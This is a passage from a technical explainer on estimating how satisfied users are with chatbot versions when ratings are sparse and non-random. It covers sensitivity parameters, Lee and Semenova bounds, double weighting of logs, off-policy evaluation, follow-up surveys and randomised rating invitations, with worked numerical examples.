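The first term comes from frequent users and the second from occasional ones. With ε = 1, the total is 76.7%, which gives the earlier estimate of +1.7 points. The total equals the old version's 75% when ε ≈ 1.10. The weights before normalisation are then 0.820 for frequent users and 0.313 for occasional ones, and 480 × 0.820 + 180 × 0.313 = 450 positive ratings out of 600. So the estimated effect changes sign if the newly engaged are about 10% more satisfied than always-engaged users of the same type. Among frequent users, this would mean that 86% of the newly engaged were satisfied, compared with 79% of the always-engaged.

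A second parameter relaxes monotonicity. Ding and Lu let ξ be the number of users who would rate only the old version divided by the number who would rate only the new one. The data limit its size:

it cannot exceed p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub> or (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>), whichever is smaller.

In the running example, the limit on ξ is 2/3 overall but only 1/3 for occasional users. Ding and Lu use the same ξ for every kind of user, so the limit of 1/3 applies to everyone. If principal ignorability still holds in both arms, the effect falls from +1.7 points at ξ = 0 to +0.7 at ξ = 1/4 and zero at ξ = 1/3. It cannot become negative, because changing ξ alters only how many users of each type are always-engaged, and the new version has no estimated effect on frequent users and a positive one on occasional users.

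Ding and Lu vary the two parameters separately. They argue that researchers should always report a sensitivity analysis with a principal stratification estimate, because neither assumption can be verified from the data.

### Choosing a scale and a range

A ratio of averages works badly for yes-or-no outcomes. If ε were 2 in the running example, 137% of newly engaged frequent users would have to be satisfied. Nguyen, Stuart and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation*, point out this flaw and offer alternatives:

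| Parameter | Type of outcome it suits |
|---|---|
| Odds ratio | Yes or no, such as thumbs up |
| Generalised odds ratio | A score with a minimum and a maximum |
| Ratio of averages | A non-negative quantity, such as minutes |
| Standardised mean difference | A score measured in standard deviations |

They devised these for *one-sided noncompliance*, where people in the control group have no access to the treatment. In their example, unemployed workers were either offered a week's training or given a booklet of job-search tips. Just over half of those offered training attended. The control group mixes people who would have attended with people who would not, and the parameter compares how those two groups fare without an offer. In a rating test, the algebra is the same, but the mixture is in the new version's arm, so the parameter compares satisfaction with the new version between the newly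 engaged and the always-engaged.

The choice of scale matters when reading the results:

| Assumed value | Effect if it is a ratio of averages | Effect if it is an odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12.7 | +5.2 |
| 1 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| 1.25 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Impossible | −1.5 |

The estimate changes sign at an odds ratio of about 1.42 or a ratio of averages of 1.10, and these two values describe nearly the same difference between people. As the odds ratio goes from zero to infinity, the estimate moves from +21.7 to −11.7, which are the bounds from trimming within groups. A common ratio of averages can only range from 0.4 to 1.32 without producing impossible percentages, and the estimates over that range run from +15.7 to −3.4. Trying every possible ratio of averages would therefore still miss some effects that fit the data.

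As with Bayesian priors on response behaviour, the plausible range for ε has to come from outside the ratings. In the flu-shot experiment, where the outcome was a flu-related hospital visit, Ding and Lu thought that patients who would get the shot regardless of the reminder letter were probably the weakest. Patients who got it only because of the letter should then have fewer hospital visits, which puts ε below one. A provider can reason similarly about a rating button. If the new version mainly prompts complaints from people who usually stay silent, ε is below one and +1.7 is an underestimate. If its warmth prompts satisfied users to click, ε is above one.

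The provider can gauge how large an unmeasured difference between the newly engaged and the always-engaged might be by leaving out a covariate it does have, such as frequency of use. Assuming principal ignorability within each type of user, 66.7% of the newly engaged and 76.7% of the always-engaged are satisfied with the new version when frequency of use is ignored. That is an odds ratio of 0.61, or 1.64 in the other direction. An unmeasured trait as important as frequency of use, but working the opposite way, would therefore be enough to reverse the sign of the +1.7-point estimate, which makes the estimate fragile even before considering its standard error of 2.2 points. In a larger test, the analyst should also report the odds ratio at which the confidence interval first includes zero.

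### Are bounds too wide to be useful?

Xie and colleagues considered Horowitz–Manski and Lee bounds for Snap's experiments, but objected that such methods gave ranges too wide to be informative or needed assumptions too restrictive for industry. Ding and Lu also note that bounds are often too wide. Kim and Lee (2026) support this criticism with a simulation in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*. They drew repeated samples of 100,000 people, about half of whom had an observed outcome, and set the true effect to 0.25. The Lee bounds contained both the true effect and zero in every sample, so they never showed whether the effect was positive or negative.

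In the same simulation, a method by Bo Honoré and Luojia Hu gave much narrower bounds by assuming a linear model of selection. That assumption was false here, and the bounds never contained the true value.

It was also a hard test for Lee's method because monotonicity failed. The parameters imply that the treatment made outcomes less likely to be observed for about 18% of people and more likely for the rest. The direction depended on a known covariate. Semenova's generalised bounds address this situation, but Kim and Lee did not include them in the comparison. In their study of US wages, Lee's bounds excluded zero for six of eight gaps between racial groups or between men and women. Race and sex are not randomly assigned, though, so these results are weaker evidence about how the method performs in experiments.

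Kim and Lee's method gives a single estimate instead of a range. It assumes that, given the covariates, selection bias depends only on the probability of being observed. This assumption fails in the comparison of the warmer assistant with the old version. Response rates were similar for the warmer assistant's users with easy tasks (4.2%) and the old version's users with hard tasks (4.0%), but ratings understated satisfaction by 4 points in the first group and 25 in the second.

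How wide Lee's bounds are depends mainly on how much engagement changes. For a yes-or-no outcome under monotonicity, the gap between them is at most

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_0},$$

the relative rise in engagement. In the running example, that is 50 points, reduced to 40 because satisfaction cannot exceed 100%. If the response rate had risen from 6.0% to 6.1%, the gap would have been at most 1.7 points. Kurisu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they randomly split 1,397 people from a US time-use survey into two groups and deleted some of their answers. There was no treatment, so the true effect was zero. With 90% of answers kept in one group and 85% in the other, their bounds on the share of time spent on leisure were 4.7 points apart. When they kept only 70% in the second group, the gap grew to 13.5 points.

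Snap's engagement gaps are tiny. In its experiment on notification volume, the share of users with a value for the metric was 0.45 points lower in the treated arm, so the analyst would trim only 0.66% of the control users with a value. If the metric were normally distributed, this trimming would move an average by about 0.019 standard deviations. With 10 million users in each arm, however, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0005 standard deviations. Snap's complaint is therefore fair for its own purposes, because it looks for effects much smaller than even these narrow bounds can detect. But a team that wants to know whether satisfaction changed by three points could still learn a lot from bounds that are one point apart.

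A small gap in engagement is reassuring only if monotonicity holds. In the equal-rates example, there is nothing to trim, so both of Lee's bounds equal −35 points, even though the true effect was zero.

### Letting the direction vary between users

Semenova's generalised bounds weaken monotonicity by letting its direction depend on covariates. The analyst trims the new version's raters in covariate groups where it raises engagement, and the old version's raters in groups where the new version lowers it. The overall bound averages the results across users, weighting each group by its always-engaged share, which is the smaller of its response rates under the two versions.

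Suppose the positive ratings in the equal-rates example divide like this between advice seekers and programmers:

| | Advice seekers | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings of the old version | 315 of 400 | 135 of 200 |
| Positive ratings of the new version | 110 of 250 | 130 of 350 |
| Whose raters to trim | Old version, by 150 | New version, by 150 |
| Always-engaged | 250 | 200 |
| Possible effect (points) | −56 to −22 | −67.5 to −2.5 |

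The overall range is −61 to −13 points, which is more cautious than Lee's −35 but still excludes the true value of zero. These totals are consistent with 100 advice seekers who would rate only the new version and 50 programmers who would rate only the old one, so the weaker assumption fails too. Semenova notes that the assumption's weakest form, which uses all the covariates, is untestable. She also warns that assuming engagement moves in one direction for everyone, when the data suggest otherwise, makes the bounds artificially narrow.

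Good covariates can make the generalised bounds very informative. In the Job Corps training experiment, Semenova had 5,177 baseline variables for 9,145 applicants and found that the programme raised employment for some kinds of people and lowered it for others. For people who would have had jobs with or without the programme, she bounded the effect on week 90 wages between 4.0% and 4.6%, but her bounds for wage growth between weeks 104 and 208 ranged from −11% to +11%. In a lottery for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, her bounds showed benefits on every measure of health, while conventional bounds left the direction of the effects unclear.

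Usage data alone is unlikely to give a chatbot provider bounds as narrow as the week-90 result. Bounds stay wide when covariates leave much of the variation in satisfaction unexplained, and two people with the same account history can easily disagree about a reply.

### Ranges for individual users

All these bounds concern an average, but a provider may want to know how much one person's outcome would change. Lee (2026), in *Conformalized Lee Inference*, adapts the 2009 bounds to this question; the author, Jung Hyub Lee, is not the economist who devised them. The method uses *conformal prediction*, which builds a range around a model's prediction from the errors the model made on other people. Suppose a provider has graded scores for replies, and wants ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time:

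1. Fit a model that predicts scores to some of the engaged users who got the new version.
2. Measure its errors on the rest of them.
3. Find the error size that 93.3% of them do not exceed, and use it to put a range around each prediction.
4. For an engaged user of the old version, who must be always-engaged under monotonicity, predict the score under the new version. Subtract the score that the user actually had from both ends of the range.

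Ordinary conformal prediction would use 90% in the third step. The adjusted figure is 1 − απ, or about 93.3%, where α is the acceptable error rate, here 10%, and π is the share of the new version's engaged users who are always-engaged, here two thirds. Only 6.7% of the new version's engaged users then have errors beyond the cut-off. Even if all of them are always-engaged, they make up no more than 10% of the always-engaged group.

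In simulations where the always-engaged users had hard-to-predict outcomes, ordinary 90% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. The adjusted ranges contained it 91% of the time and were 28% wider. These rates are averages over many people and may not hold for a particular user.

In the Job Corps data, most people's ranges included both a gain and a loss in wages. The method would add almost nothing for thumbs ratings. At least 20% of raters of each type were dissatisfied with the new version, so a range that must be right 90% of the time would usually have to include both thumbs up and thumbs down.

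## Logged samples without random assignment

Weighting and Lee's bounds both assume random assignment. Providers also evaluate models from stored conversations without random assignment, because users picked a model from a menu or everyone moved to the new version on the same day. The two versions' users may then differ before either version has affected them.

### Three probabilities in one weight

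A conversation supplies a usable rating of version z only if the user gets version z, the user rates it, and the provider's sample includes it. The rating's weight is one over the product of the three probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{\ell\;c_z(x)\;p_z(x)}.$$

Here ℓ is the probability that the provider sampled the conversation, c<sub>z</sub>(x) is the probability that a user with covariates x got version z, and p<sub>z</sub>(x) is the response rate.

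| Probability | Who determines the result | Does the provider know it? |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ: the sample includes the conversation | The provider | Yes, if it saved the sampling rule |
| c<sub>z</sub>(x): the user got this version | The user or an automatic router | Only if the system chose at random and recorded the chance |
| p<sub>z</sub>(x): the user rated it | The user | No |

If ℓ is known, it can depend on anything in the log, even the rating itself. For example, if the provider keeps every thumbs down and one in ten thumbs up, weights of 1 and 10 correct for the unequal sampling. The provider has to model the response rate using conversations both with and without ratings. Users who refuse to have their data stored have zero probability of being included, so no weight can represent them.

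Suppose users hold 100,000 conversations, half of them about coding, and choose between a standard model and an advanced one. The provider samples half of the coding conversations and a fifth of the rest:

| | ℓ | c | p | Weight | Sampled ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, coding | 50% | 80% | 5% | 50 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Advanced, other | 20% | 20% | 4% | 625 | 80 | 72 |
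| Standard, coding | 50% | 20% | 10% | 100 | 500 | 250 |
| Standard, other | 20% | 80% | 5% | 125 | 400 | 320 |

The raw positive share is 62.2% for the advanced model and 63.3% for the standard one. With the combined weight, the estimates are 75% and 65%, a 10-point advantage for the advanced model. Correcting for sampling and rating but not for model choice gives 66% for the advanced model and 74% for the standard one, which is further from the right answer than the raw comparison. Although the advanced model has 1,080 ratings, 80 of them represent half of all conversations, so the effective sample size for its weighted estimate is only about 296.

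Negi (2020), in *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes*, sets out what the last two factors require. Besides response ignorability, the choice of version must be unrelated to the potential outcomes among users with the same covariates. Every kind of user must also have some chance of getting each version and of responding. Negi tested double weighting on a US job-training programme that also had an experimental benchmark, and it came much closer to the benchmark than an unweighted comparison did.

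The always-engaged effect needs a similar adjustment. If the new version can only raise engagement, its raters get the weight p<sub>0</sub>(x)/{p<sub>1</sub>(x)c<sub>1</sub>(x)} and the old version's raters get 1/c<sub>0</sub>(x). Both weights are divided by ℓ where sampling was unequal. Jiang and colleagues also assume that, given the covariates, the choice of version is unrelated to S(0), S(1), Y(0) and Y(1). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the formula for the simpler case where nobody can engage without the treatment, as with the tutors who could not request AI feedback.

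### Logs from one version, and before-and-after comparisons

If the provider has logs of only one version, no weight can recover the always-engaged. In the original example, 900 of the new version's 10,000 users rated a reply. Those logs show S(1) for each user but not S(0), so the always-engaged could be all 900 or none of them. Monotonicity doesn't help, because it makes the group's size equal to p<sub>0</sub>, which can't be measured without data on the old version.

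The provider can compare the new version's logs with the old version's logs from before the launch. If everyone switched on the same day, the chance of getting the new version was zero before that day and one after it, so the provider has to assume that nothing else relevant changed.

How people use an AI system can change within three months. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations in its Claude app from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because some students were on winter break and new sign-ups brought more casual users. If coursework conversations satisfied people 30 points more often than personal ones, this shift alone would lower average satisfaction by 2.1 points. The February sample also coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so an analyst who only compared satisfaction before and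 after could have blamed the new model for that drop.

Weighting by type of task would correct for the change in tasks, but the users had changed too. In the February data, Claude judged conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. Within the same narrow tasks, the gap was still about 3 points. Following the same people across the launch wouldn't fully solve this, because they gain experience in the meantime and the dissatisfied ones may leave.

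### When users choose the model

If both versions stay available, they can be compared over the same period, but users choose between them. Among paying users of the Claude app, Anthropic found that Opus, the most capable class of model, handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Its share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that people earn for doing the task. The provider can see the task and adjust for it, but cannot adjust for an unrecorded preference for long answers that affects both which model a person picks and how the person rates it.

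*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) shows how badly adjustment can perform when people choose for themselves. The study covered four Twitter features that users could switch off, each in an experiment with millions of users. A control group never had the feature. Everyone else had it by default, and between 1% and 10% of them opted out. The randomised comparison gave a benchmark for the feature's effect on people who kept it. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who had opted out, as an analyst without an experiment would have to.

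They tried a raw comparison, exact matching, regression and inverse probability weighting. Regression and weighting used twelve covariates, including account age, number of followers and privacy settings.

| Feature | Outcome | Result without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong sign |
| Personalised emails | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong sign |
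| Algorithmic timeline | Minutes on the timeline | Wrong sign |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | Blocks of strangers | Right sign, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

All four methods failed in this way, even though weighting had brought nearly every covariate within the usual balance limit of 0.1 standard deviations. They may have failed because people who change their settings are heavy users anyway, or because people opt out when a feature makes Twitter worse for them, so their preferences affect both the choice and the time they spend. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" because platforms offer choices when they cannot model what people want, but adjusting for those choices requires such a model.

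The timeline benchmark is weaker than the other three because the researchers kept only people who visited Twitter during the study and used one type of timeline throughout, and the feature could have affected both. The features were also on by default and had no start date, so the researchers had no measure of activity just before treatment. A provider that launches a model has a start date and could adjust for each user's earlier ratings. Negi cites research on job training in which adjusting for past earnings removed much of the bias. A chatbot provider might therefore do better than the Twitter analysts, but it would need an experiment to find out.

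### Scoring replies with a small experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose a way to evaluate models with only a small experiment. They separate what each model would have written in answer to a prompt from how satisfied users would have been with that reply. The provider can get the replies by running the models again on stored prompts, but to estimate satisfaction it needs ratings from an experiment that assigned models at random.

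Suppose many users send the same prompt, and half of them privately prefer short answers. Model A answers briefly 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time:

| | Satisfied with a short reply | Satisfied with a long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer short replies | 90% | 50% |
| Users who prefer long replies | 30% | 80% |
| All users | 60% | 65% |

If everyone used model A, 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% = 61% would be satisfied, and if everyone used model B, 64% would be. Now suppose users choose, and 90% of those who like short replies pick A while 90% of the others pick B. Then 77.8% of A's users and 68.8% of B's are satisfied, so A looks 9 points better in the logs even though B is better overall. Comparing only users who got the same kind of reply doesn't fix this. In the logs, 74.4% of people who got a short reply are satisfied, because most of them had chosen the model that tends to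 give one.

In an experiment, a coin toss decides which model each person gets, so people who get short replies have the same mix of tastes as everyone else. Short replies score 60% in the experiment and long ones score 65%. Replaying the models shows how often each gives a short reply, and weighting the scores by these rates gives 61% for one model and 64% for the other.

Let R be the reply and g(x, r) the average outcome in the experiment for people who sent prompt x and received reply r. The theorem is

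$$E[Y(z)\mid X=x]=E_{R\sim\text{replay}(x,z)}\bigl[g(x,R)\bigr].$$

Averaging over prompts gives the model's value for the whole population. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay produces replies with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and the experiment could have produced any reply that replay does.
3. The outcome means the same thing in every data source. Given the prompt, the reply and the user's hidden traits, its distribution is also the same.
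4. Given the prompt and the model, the reply doesn't depend on the user's hidden traits.
5. The experiment's prompts come from the population that the provider cares about.

Under random assignment, hidden traits are unrelated to the model, and by the fourth assumption they are also unrelated to the reply once the prompt and model are fixed. The people who receive a given reply in the experiment are therefore representative of everyone who sends that prompt, which makes g an unbiased score. The third assumption means this score also applies to a full launch, the second ensures the right mix of replies, and the fifth allows averaging over prompts.

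The result doesn't depend on the observational logs, though they can reduce random error. For models in the experiment, random assignment alone would also give an unbiased comparison. Replay makes better use of the ratings, because a rating of one model's short reply also helps to score another model's short replies. The same reasoning would extend to a model outside the experiment if its replies resembled those scored in the experiment, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

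### How the three sources performed together

To test ways of combining the data, Jin and Syrgkanis used 48 news articles, each summarised by 20 systems. A language model graded every summary, and the researchers simulated four kinds of reader who weighted the grades differently. They built the "logs" by letting simulated readers choose systems, and the "experiment" by choosing at random. The table shows regret, the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1 between the best system for each article and the system that a method recommended:

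| Method | 2,000 logs, 20 randomised | 2,000 logs, 200 randomised | 20,000 logs, 20 randomised | 20,000 logs, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Logs only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Pooling had the best average rank across 48 settings, but the logs alone did almost as well, and they beat the experiment when it had only 20 ratings. Self-selection evidently did little harm to recommendations in this benchmark, perhaps because all the simulated readers valued the same four qualities to some degree. The Twitter results are a better guide to how much harm self-selection can do among real people.

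Randomised data helped more with estimating each system's average score. Estimates from 20,000 logs had a typical error of 0.048. Correcting them with 100 randomised ratings reduced the error only to 0.046, but using 800 reduced it to 0.031.

A second benchmark used coding agents that had written patches for real software faults. The best method depended on how the score was defined. When the score mostly reflected qualities such as a patch's size, it helped to learn a compact description of patches from the logs and then use the experiment to score the patches. Once more than about a quarter of the weight was on whether the patch fixed the fault, that description left out too much, and methods that learned from the logged outcomes did better. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

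### Longer conversations and unrated replies

The theorem covers single replies. In a longer conversation, users' hidden traits affect what they write next, and so affect later replies. Suppose half of the people who like short answers ask for a shorter version whenever they get a long one. If first replies are equally often short and long, people who like short answers make up 60% of those whose final reply is short, up from half. Short replies would then score 66% instead of 60%, even though the experiment assigned models at random.

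Treating the conversation so far as part of the prompt doesn't make the method valid for whole conversations. A stored third message is the user's reply to what the old model wrote, so running a new model on it shows how the new model would continue a conversation the old model had. Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that their fourth assumption generally fails in such cases.

Unrated replies are a separate problem. In the benchmarks, every output had a score. With a rating button, the experiment measures g(x, r) only for people who click. Suppose dissatisfied readers of short replies are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, while readers of long replies are equally likely to rate either way. The experiment would then put satisfaction with short replies at 60/(60 + 80) = 43% instead of 60%, and the combined estimates would be 47% for model A and 61% for model B. Model B's lead would grow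 from 3 points to 13. The provider still needs a model of who rates, or another way to measure satisfaction.

### Off-policy evaluation with missing ratings

Researchers who work on recommender systems call this kind of task *off-policy evaluation*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to show, such as a reply, a film or a tool, and the aim is to estimate how a new policy would perform from logs that another policy produced. The standard estimate is

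$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A_i\mid X_i)}{P_{\text{log}}(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i,$$

where A<sub>i</sub> is what the system showed. If the old policy showed an item 10% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, each record of that item counts three times.

This corrects for what the system chose to show, but not for missing outcomes. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* that the estimate is biased when some outcomes go unrecorded, even if the choice probabilities are exactly right. They also divide by the probability of observing the outcome, which gives the same double weight as Negi's. In simulations, using the true observation probabilities removed the bias but made the estimates very noisy. A cruder version using one average probability for each screen position was slightly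 biased but had the smallest overall error. At the strongest level of bias tested, its mean squared error was about 88% lower than with no correction.

Despite the paper's title, outcomes in this model are missing at random in the usual sense, because the chance of observing one depends on the user's context and the item's position, not on the outcome itself. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study cases where missingness can depend on the outcome, and show that the usual estimates can then be biased. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) try to correct for this by using what happens next as a proxy for the missing outcome. For a chatbot, the proxy might be whether the user comes back the next day. Coming back would have to be related to satisfaction but, among equally satisfied users,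 unrelated to whether they rated. That assumption would be hard to defend, because keen users may both return and rate.

### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies a combined weight to data from a real AI assistant. Seven students used a health coach built on the language model Qwen3, which could search the web, run code and send emails. They rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars. The researchers wanted to know whether the coach should use its tools more or less often.

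Their estimate of satisfaction under a new policy averages the following over all replies:

$$\hat q(x_t,\text{new})+\frac{S_t}{\hat p_t}\,w_t\,\{Y_t-\hat q(x_t,a_t)\}.$$

Like the earlier combined estimators, this one uses the observed ratings to correct a predicted rating, q̂. Here w<sub>t</sub> is the ratio of the new policy's choice probability to the old policy's, and p̂<sub>t</sub> is the modelled probability of a rating.

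The rating model had an AUC of 0.712, so it would give a rated reply a higher probability than an unrated one about 71% of the time. AUC measures how well the model ranks replies, but accurate weights require accurate probabilities. Ozolcer and Bae report calibration errors only for their model of how the coach chose its tools (0.157) and its style (0.050). An error of 0.157 is large for weighting. If the coach used a tool 30% of the time and the model predicted 46%, the weight would be about a third too small.

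Always using a tool scored highest on a measure that combined satisfaction with other goals, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. On satisfaction alone, always using a tool scored slightly lower than never using one. Both policies scored more than 0.6 standard deviations below zero on the standardised satisfaction scale, which is odd because the students had rated replies without tools above average. Differences in style or errors in the models might explain this.

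The researchers also estimated that constant tool use would greatly reduce satisfaction among people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. They had divided seven people into four such groups, so at least one group had no more than one person. They call the findings early and the sample too small for firm statistical conclusions. The study shows how to set up the calculation, but it was an easy test of the rating correction. Participants rated 80% of replies, so the average correction for missing ratings was about 1.25, whereas it would be about 167 at the 0.6% response rate of Google's coding assistant.

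### Recording exact choice probabilities

Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct how their own system made its choices. A system that chooses at random can record the probability of each choice as it makes it. Netflix does this when it selects artwork for films and series, according to Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*. For a small share of traffic, a randomised policy picks the image and the system logs the exact probability of each pick. The researchers consider this the most important reason their offline estimates track the results of live tests.

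Netflix used exact probabilities to evaluate two changes to its artwork model offline. The two changes together did best, with estimated gains of up to 5.7% on one screen layout. In live A/B tests lasting at least four weeks, only the combination clearly improved the company's main discovery metric, by 0.127%. One of the changes on its own had estimated offline gains of 1.7% and 2.2% on two layouts, but its live result was not statistically significant. The offline estimates helped Netflix pick the right candidate but did not predict the size of its live gain.

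The probabilities used to choose which items to show also affect the accuracy of the estimates. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that would recommend only the best ten. When items were chosen uniformly from the catalogue, most of the data covered items that the new policy would never show. With 1,000 observations concentrated on promising items, the estimates were as accurate as with 100,000 uniform ones. But if the observations are too concentrated, the logs may contain nothing about an item that the new policy would recommend.

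A chatbot provider could do the same if a router sometimes chose the model at random and stored the probability it used. This would make c<sub>z</sub>(x) in the combined weight exact, but not the response rate. Netflix avoids that problem because its logs record whether each person played the title, while a chatbot's logs don't record whether each person was satisfied.

### Recording the reply that the user did not see

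Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a single deployed model's replies amount to many small experiments. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) show how to use this randomness to study features of replies, such as friendliness, in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. For each prompt, the provider stores a second reply that the model could have given and the relative probability of the two replies.

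Pairs in which both replies are equally friendly can't be used to measure the effect of friendliness. In the other pairs, chance decided whether the user saw the friendlier reply. If the two replies were equally likely to be shown, the provider can simply compare outcomes between users who saw the friendlier reply and users who saw the other. If the friendlier reply had a 75% chance of being shown, the provider weights its outcomes by 4/3 and the other reply's outcomes by 4. This works even if the model is friendlier to certain users for reasons that nobody recorded, because it wrote both replies in a pair for the same user and prompt.

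Some commercial models return the probability of each word they produce, which the provider can use to calculate the relative probability of two replies. For other models, the provider can generate several more replies to the same prompt and count how many are friendly. Generating a second reply to every prompt doubles the cost, but the provider can do this later and for only a sample of prompts.

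The estimate includes the effects of any other features that tend to come with friendliness in that model's replies. If friendly replies are also longer, part of the effect may be due to length. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant effect for a company deciding whether to make its system friendlier, because the change would bring those other features too.

Most replies would still have no rating, and it would be unknown whether the user would have rated the second reply. But within each pair, assignment is random with a known probability, as principal scores and Lee's bounds require. The provider could treat the friendlier reply as the new version and the other as the old one, then compare response rates across pairs. Under monotonicity, that would give the share of always-engaged users from one model's logs.

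## Collecting data that makes the assumptions testable or unnecessary

Ratings alone don't show how satisfied nonrespondents are. Weighting and bounds can't supply that information, but a provider can collect it.

### Following up silent users

The most direct way to learn about users who don't respond is to ask some of them. In 1946 the survey statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing everyone a cheap questionnaire, then interviewing a random sample of the people who did not reply. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) recommends the same design for data missing from medical records, where researchers might telephone patients or read their charts. The paper takes the name *double sampling* from a 2001 paper by Frangakis and Rubin.

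Double sampling replaces response ignorability. Silent users may differ from raters in any way, because the random draw makes the sampled ones representative of the rest. Average satisfaction with version z is then

$$E[Y(z)]=p_z\,\bar y_{z,\text{raters}}+(1-p_z)\,\bar y_{z,\text{silent}}.$$

Take the warmer assistant, which doubled satisfied users' response rate without satisfying anyone new:

| | Old version | New version |
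|---|---|---|
| Raters | 320 | 460 |
| Satisfied, among raters | 43.8% | 60.9% |
| Silent users | 9,680 | 9,540 |
| Satisfied, among silent users | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Satisfied, among all users | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the provider surveys 500 silent users per arm and all of them answer, the estimated effect is zero on average, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. Almost all of that error comes from the survey, since each answer represents about 19 people. To reduce the standard error to one point, the provider would need about 3,800 answers per arm. The provider can also use the survey to explain the 17-point gain in the ratings, because knowing how many users are satisfied lets it work out how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate each version.

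Many people will ignore the survey too. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) fills in the remaining gaps with the best and worst possible values. In an online experiment about news stories, 536 of 1,980 participants had skipped the final questionnaire. The researchers picked 100 of them at random and offered them $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 answered. On a scale from 0 to 6, the range of possible effects shrank from between −1.54 and 1.71 to between −0.34 and 0.57.

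A chatbot provider would gain less from the same success rate, because nearly all its users are silent to begin with:

| Share of surveyed users who answer | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|
| No survey | −95 to +97 |
| 72% | −27 to +27 |
| 90% | −10 to +10 |
| 95% | −5 to +5 |

Money is therefore better spent persuading a few hundred people to answer than sending thousands of surveys that most ignore. Coppock and colleagues also propose an intermediate assumption, that only a share δ of nonrespondents are atypical. With 72% answering and δ = 10%, the range narrows to about −2.7 to +2.7 points.

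The design also assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given at first, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A payment might make them rate more generously, or they might discover during a week's delay that the assistant's code doesn't work. A provider can check this assumption by sending the follow-up survey to some users who did rate at first and comparing their two answers. It should also contact people outside the app, because a survey that appears at the next login reaches only users who come back, and the version they were given may affect who does.

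### Randomising the invitation to rate

*A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition* (DiNardo, Matsudaira and colleagues, 2021) suggests randomising how hard researchers try to get a response from each participant. A provider could show half the users in each arm the ordinary button and the other half a visible request to rate. Let V be 1 for users who get the request. V is an *instrument* for response because it changes who rates but is assigned at random. The two halves are therefore equally satisfied on average, unless the request itself changes how people feel.

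Let u<sub>v</sub> be thumbs up per user and p<sub>v</sub> the response rate under invitation v, within one version's arm. The useful quantity is

$$\delta=\frac{u_1-u_0}{p_1-p_0}.$$

If the request never discourages anyone from rating, δ is the proportion of satisfied users among those who rate only because of the request. It describes users whose ratings the ordinary button does not collect, but not everyone who stays silent.

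To get from one to the other, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, assume that the invitation multiplies everyone's chance of staying silent by the same factor. The people whom it recruits are then a representative sample of the silent. This replaces response ignorability with an assumption about how the invitation works. Two possible requests, each tried on 10,000 users of the old version, show how much depends on it:

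| | Ordinary button | Request that cuts everyone's chance of silence by a tenth | Request that doubles everyone's chance of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who rate | 140 | 826 | 280 |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 180 | 462 | 360 |
| Satisfied share of the added raters (δ) | – | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| Estimated satisfaction of all users | – | 70.0% | 43.8% |

In the middle column, the condition holds and the method recovers the true 70%. In the last column, the request amplifies existing habits, so the added raters are as unrepresentative as the original ones. Both reactions seem plausible. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to an HIV survey in Botswana that assigned interviewers at random. They argue that an interviewer's experience and people's own risk factors affect agreement to a test through separate mechanisms. That is harder to argue for a rating request, which may work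 best on people who already have something to say.

With three or more strengths of invitation, an analyst can partly test the condition, because δ should be the same for every pair of strengths if the condition holds. Different values would refute the condition, but it could still be false if the values matched. For example, a request that doubled response and a stronger one that quadrupled it would both give 43.8%.

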